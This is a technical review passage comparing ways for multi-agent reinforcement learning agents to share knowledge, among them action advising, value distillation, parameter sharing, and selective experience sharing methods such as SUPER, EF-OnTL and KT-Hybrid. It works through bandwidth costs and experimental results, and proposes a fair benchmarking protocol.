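Some advising methods require more than the table suggests. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an adviser could usually help only if its advice came from the exact state the student asked about. Two agents may never meet the same state in a task with many measurements, so their method also lets agents use advice from slightly different states.

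Experience is the only kind of message that records what happened rather than what the sender inferred, but it can still mislead a teammate with a different role. In the hallway, B's record of moving from cell 16 to the right-hand end and earning a reward of 1 is accurate, but B earned that reward because A was at the left. If A learns from this record at a rate of 0.1, its value for going right rises from 0 to 0.1. This error is smaller than the one from copying B's Q-value, but it grows each time A draws the record from its replay buffer.

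### The size of a message

Tan asked in 1993 what burdens cooperation places on agents, and communication is one of them. With 18 possible actions, as on a full Atari joystick, a teacher needs 5 bits to name one, because 4 bits distinguish only 16 options. Sending a 32-bit Q-value and the number of its action takes 37 bits. Sending a probability for every action, as teachers do in Zu and colleagues' method, takes 576. A return distribution with 51 probabilities of 32 bits each takes 1,632 bits for a single state-action pair, or 29,376 bits for all 18 actions in one state. A teacher can give 1,000 pieces of advice in 5,000 bits, about as many as it needs to send return distributions for three state-action pairs.

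But if the teacher can't see the student's state, the student must send that too. In Castagna's version of robot soccer, an observation has 95 numbers, or 3,040 bits. In an 18-action task with observations of that size, a request and its answer would take 3,045 bits. A state-action pair with its return distribution would take 4,677 bits, and a full experience, which includes two observations and a reward, would take 6,117. The 326-fold difference between advice and distillation therefore shrinks to about 1.5-fold unless the teacher can already see the student's state.

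The number of messages then matters more than their content. In CartPole, an observation consists of four 32-bit numbers and there are two actions, so 1,000 requests with answers take 1,000 × (128 + 1) = 129,000 bits. An agent using LTCR, the method that distills return distributions between peers, uploads its states and actions to a shared memory. Over 100,000 steps, this takes 12.9 million bits, not counting the predictions the agent sends. An advising method in which every agent reports its state at every step sends about as much.

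These uploads also weaken the case for distilling values instead of sharing experience. Adding the reward would make each upload 32 bits (25%) larger. Teammates would then have the agent's complete experience if the uploads arrive in order, because each one supplies the next state for the one before it. FedQHD, which fits teammates' averaged Q-values in one calculation, uses much less bandwidth because its agents send Q-values for only 200 states that a server picks. In CartPole, that is 200 × 2 × 32 = 12,800 bits per agent in each round, plus the states themselves whenever the sample changes.

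Slow advice also delays the whole team, because a student needs the advice before it acts, whereas predictions and experiences can wait until the next round of training.

### Does distillation avoid judging what a student needs?

The main argument for distillation is that nobody has to work out what a student needs. In LTCR, the agents exchange predictions for a random sample of states and actions.

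Agents that use distillation still have to choose which state-action pairs to sample. Suppose the shared memory holds 10,000 pairs, and only 100 of them come from the part of the hallway that B knows and A doesn't. A random sample of 50 contains 0.5 useful pairs on average, and about 60% of samples contain none. The other pairs give A predictions about cells it already understands, some of them from a teammate that understands those cells less well. Larger samples would help but take more bandwidth and training. Choosing the useful pairs would require an estimate of what A lacks, which distillation was supposed to make unnecessary. FedQHD instead takes the states from random play, but random play rarely reaches the situations that a skilled agent meets.

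The agents also have to decide how often to distill. LTCR uses a fixed ratio throughout training, even though peers have less to exchange once their estimates agree.

Distillation also raises the question of whose values to trust. Weighting each agent's values by its visits would help, and so would copying a peer only where the peer's estimated return is higher. But advisers use the same kinds of evidence, which can fail in the same way here.

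Distillation makes the judgment less urgent. The agents don't need to make it at every step, and a poorly chosen sample wastes training instead of causing an immediate bad move. They can also use one setting for a whole batch, while an adviser needs a rule that works for each state.

### One network for everyone

Parameter sharing removes the need for teaching. All the agents use copies of one network, which a central learner trains on everyone's experience. Each copy receives only its own agent's observation and chooses only that agent's action, unlike a central controller, which sees the whole team. In the hallway, A and B would share one table of 34 values, so when B discovered the reward at the right-hand end, the same update would change the values A uses there.

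Identical agents that train together in one place have little reason to teach one another, because they can share a learner. Teaching is useful when agents can't do this, for example because they belong to different owners, use different networks, have a limited connection or start at different times.

A shared network, like copied Q-values, can fail when teammates need different roles. Adding each agent's identity to the input helps, but one agent's experience becomes less useful to another as their Q-values diverge.

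Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2023), in *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared their method with parameter sharing, which they included as a "best case" for centralized training. Parameter sharing did better in one of the three main tasks, about equally well in another and much worse in the third, where agents had to approach a target from different directions.

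### Sharing the most surprising experiences

Gerstgrasser and colleagues' method, SUPER, adds one step to ordinary deep Q-learning. Each agent selects a small share of its experiences with the largest TD errors, those that differed most from its predictions, and sends them to all its teammates, who add them directly to their replay buffers.

The simplest version compares each new error with the last 1,500. To share 10% of its experiences, the agent sends any whose error would rank among the 150 largest. Another version assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and calculates the cutoff from their mean and variance, so the agent doesn't have to store all 1,500. Changing the chosen percentage affected the amount shared less than in the first version, possibly because the published formula multiplies the variance by a constant that would normally go with the standard deviation. In a third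 version, the agent shares experiences at random but favors those with large errors. This did about as well as the other two or worse.

In the main tests, the agents' sharing target was 10%. The task with different directions was Pursuit, where agents earn rewards only by catching evaders together. After 800,000 training steps, teams using SUPER earned 454.5 per episode, compared with 181.4 without sharing. In Battle, a fight between two teams, SUPER raised the team's reward from −19.0 to 5.5 midway through training. In Adversarial-Pursuit, where the learners were the prey, it raised the reward from −719.8 to −506.3. In both games, the opponents had trained beforehand and no longer learned.

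The selection rule was essential. Teams that shared everything, or a small random sample, did significantly worse than SUPER in Pursuit and Battle, and not much better than teams that shared nothing. In Pursuit, sharing between 1% and 10% of experiences worked best, and sharing everything eventually gave slightly lower rewards than sharing nothing. *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Souza, Ramos and Ralha, 2019) found something similar with two deep Q-learners. Random sharing brought no improvement over a single agent, while the best selection method cut the number of episodes needed by 51%.

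These results are relevant to LTCR, which also draws its samples at random. If random selection loses most of the benefit of shared experience, it may also lose some of the benefit of shared predictions. However, predictions and experiences are different kinds of message, and LTCR improved on independent learning even with random samples.

SUPER uses the sender's TD error to estimate how useful an experience would be to the receiver. When B first finds the reward in the hallway, its TD error is large and it shares the discovery. Once B has learned the route, its errors there are small and it stops sharing, even if A has learned nothing about the place. An agent that joined the team late would miss most of the early discoveries. If rewards were partly random, an agent would keep sharing experiences after it had nothing more to learn from them, because they would still produce large errors.

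Gerstgrasser and colleagues acknowledge that the sender's error is only a heuristic and don't expect it to work if the agents' situations are very different. They suggest using the receiver's error instead. This would measure the receiver's need more directly, but each receiver would have to examine experiences before anyone knew whether they were worth sending.

### Letting the receiver choose

Castagna and Dusparic's method, Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning (EF-OnTL), lets the receiving agent choose what it receives. Each agent stores its recent experiences and labels each one with how uncertain the agent was at the time. Every few hundred episodes, the most confident or best-scoring agent becomes the source for all the others.

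Each receiver then estimates its own uncertainty about the source's experiences. In the version that generally worked best, it trains on those with the largest gap:

gap = receiver's uncertainty − source's uncertainty

If the receiver's uncertainty about an experience is 0.8 and the source's was 0.1, the gap is 0.7 and the experience is a good candidate. If both are 0.8, neither agent knows much about the experience and the gap is 0. The other versions pick at random from experiences with an above-average gap, or combine the gap with the receiver's TD error.

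In EF-OnTL's robot soccer test, three attackers faced a defender and a goalkeeper. Each receiver trained on 100 shared experiences every 400 episodes, or about 4,400 over the whole run. During the last 5,000 of 20,000 episodes, the attackers were on average twice as likely to score as attackers that shared nothing. A centralized multi-agent method needed nearly twice as many episodes to do as well as EF-OnTL. Students with expert advisers were far ahead for most of training, but the gap had almost closed by the end.

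The benefits were smaller elsewhere. In Cart-Pole, EF-OnTL made no clear difference until about episode 1,400 of 1,800. In the predator-and-prey game, it did slightly better than no sharing and about as well as peer advice. The researchers tried 18 settings in these two tasks and used the best one for each comparison. Sharing worked best in batches of 5,000 experiences in Cart-Pole and 500 in the predator-and-prey game.

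In one version of Castagna's ride-sharing simulation, four agents each learned to serve a different zone. They served slightly fewer passenger requests with EF-OnTL, peer advice or expert advice than with no sharing, though the drop was smallest with EF-OnTL. When the agents instead trained on demand from different times of day in the same area, EF-OnTL increased the number of requests served.

EF-OnTL's agents can communicate more than its budget suggests. In the predator game, receivers trained on 17 batches of 500 experiences, or 8,500 in total, while the peer-advice method had a budget of 85,000 actions per agent. But to choose each batch, a receiver has to evaluate the source's whole store of up to 100,000 experiences, which adds up to as many as 1.7 million over 17 rounds. Peer advice also involves more communication than its budget suggests, because the agents compare their uncertainty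 at every step. The experiment therefore doesn't show which method achieves more with the same bandwidth. EF-OnTL also takes longer to train than learning alone, because each agent updates its uncertainty model after every step.

### Experience first, advice later

Experience sharing may be more useful early in training, and action advising later. Beginners need broad knowledge of the task and have little good advice to give, while more advanced learners may only need help with particular mistakes. Liu, Li and Gao (2024) built a method called KT-Hybrid on this idea in *Hybrid knowledge transfer for MARL based on action advising and experience sharing*.

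In the first phase, agents broadcast their experiences. They share freely at first, then increasingly share only experiences with higher Q-values than their teammates have recently reported. After a fixed number of episodes, they switch to action advice. A student considers advice only from teammates with more successful episodes and a higher score on a measure of the action's importance, which each teammate bases on its own Q-values. If several teammates qualify, the student follows the one that scores highest on the two criteria combined.

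Liu and colleagues tested KT-Hybrid in a 16 × 16 minefield, where agents had 30 steps to reach a target without hitting a mine or each other. They trained the agents for 100,000 episodes, switched to advice after 10,000 and repeated the main test 30 times. KT-Hybrid succeeded more often than an experience-sharing method, an action-advising method and independent learners. With experience sharing alone, agents improved just as quickly at first, but their success rate later fell slightly. KT-Hybrid also performed best in larger teams of 5, 10 and 15 agents.

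In robot soccer, with the settings that da Silva, Glatt and Costa had used, KT-Hybrid scored more goals than AdHocTD, AdHocVisit and independent learners. Its agents switched to advice after 500 episodes. The order of the phases fits earlier results in this task, where episode sharing helped sooner than AdHocTD.

After the switch, advice becomes the larger source of communication. If every agent asks all its teammates for advice, a team of 3 can exchange 6 suggestions per step and a team of 15 can exchange 210, while broadcasting experiences takes only one message per agent. KT-Hybrid still used less communication than the advising method in the minefield, probably because its agents were already fairly competent when they began asking for advice.

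The experiment doesn't show that the combination caused the improvement. At the switch, the agents also stop learning from their replay buffers and use only their latest experience, to avoid learning from teammates' outdated behavior. This change might have improved the agents even without advice. Liu and colleagues tried switching after 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 episodes, and earlier switches worked better, though only by about 5%. They did not test a switch at the very start, which would have shown how much the experience-sharing phase contributed.

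### Which methods have met in experiments

The best-controlled comparison is by Zhu and colleagues, who tested sending actions against sending Q-values and changed nothing else. Several studies compare advice with experience sharing, including those of da Silva, Glatt and Costa; Castagna and Dusparic; and Liu and colleagues, but the methods they compare also differ in when and how much agents communicate.

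Researchers have compared distillation with fewer alternatives. The closest is the single learner with all agents' experience, which outperformed FedQHD. Nobody appears to have tested value distillation against action advice among untrained peers, or LTCR against Q-value sharing, selective experience sharing or parameter sharing. Nobody has compared SUPER with EF-OnTL either. Castagna's thesis describes SUPER but doesn't include it in the experiments, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested SUPER against centralized methods but not against advising methods.

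### A fair test

A fair comparison would start every agent from random weights, with the same learning algorithm and network. Every method would get the same number of tuning runs and the same total number of environment steps, including test games used to reward a teacher and any earlier sessions used to train one.

The agents would have equal communication budgets in bits, counting requests, state descriptions and unanswered messages. With 95-number observations and 18 actions, a million bits would be enough for about 328 advice exchanges, 213 return distributions or 163 experiences. The researchers should report computing time separately and repeat the test with several budgets, since Zhu and colleagues' results changed when messages became scarce.

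Researchers could test what agents should send by using one rule for choosing states and varying the message between an action, a Q-value, a return distribution and an experience. In a second experiment, they could keep the message the same and compare choosing states at random, by the sender's surprise and by the gap in uncertainty between the two agents. This would also directly test whether distillation can work without an estimate of the student's needs.

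At least three kinds of task are necessary: separate copies of one environment, a team task that rewards similar skills, and a task like the hallway that requires opposite roles. All agents should be tested without help, and the results should include both AUC and final performance. Five runs per method would be too few to detect the modest gains common in this field. If scores have a standard deviation of 10% across runs, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 6.3%, so the comparison could easily miss a real gain of 7%. With 20 runs per method, the standard error falls to 3.2%.

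The comparison should include independent learners and, where a central learner is possible, parameter sharing. If a shared network learns fastest in a task, a teaching method can be useful there only for agents that cannot share one.
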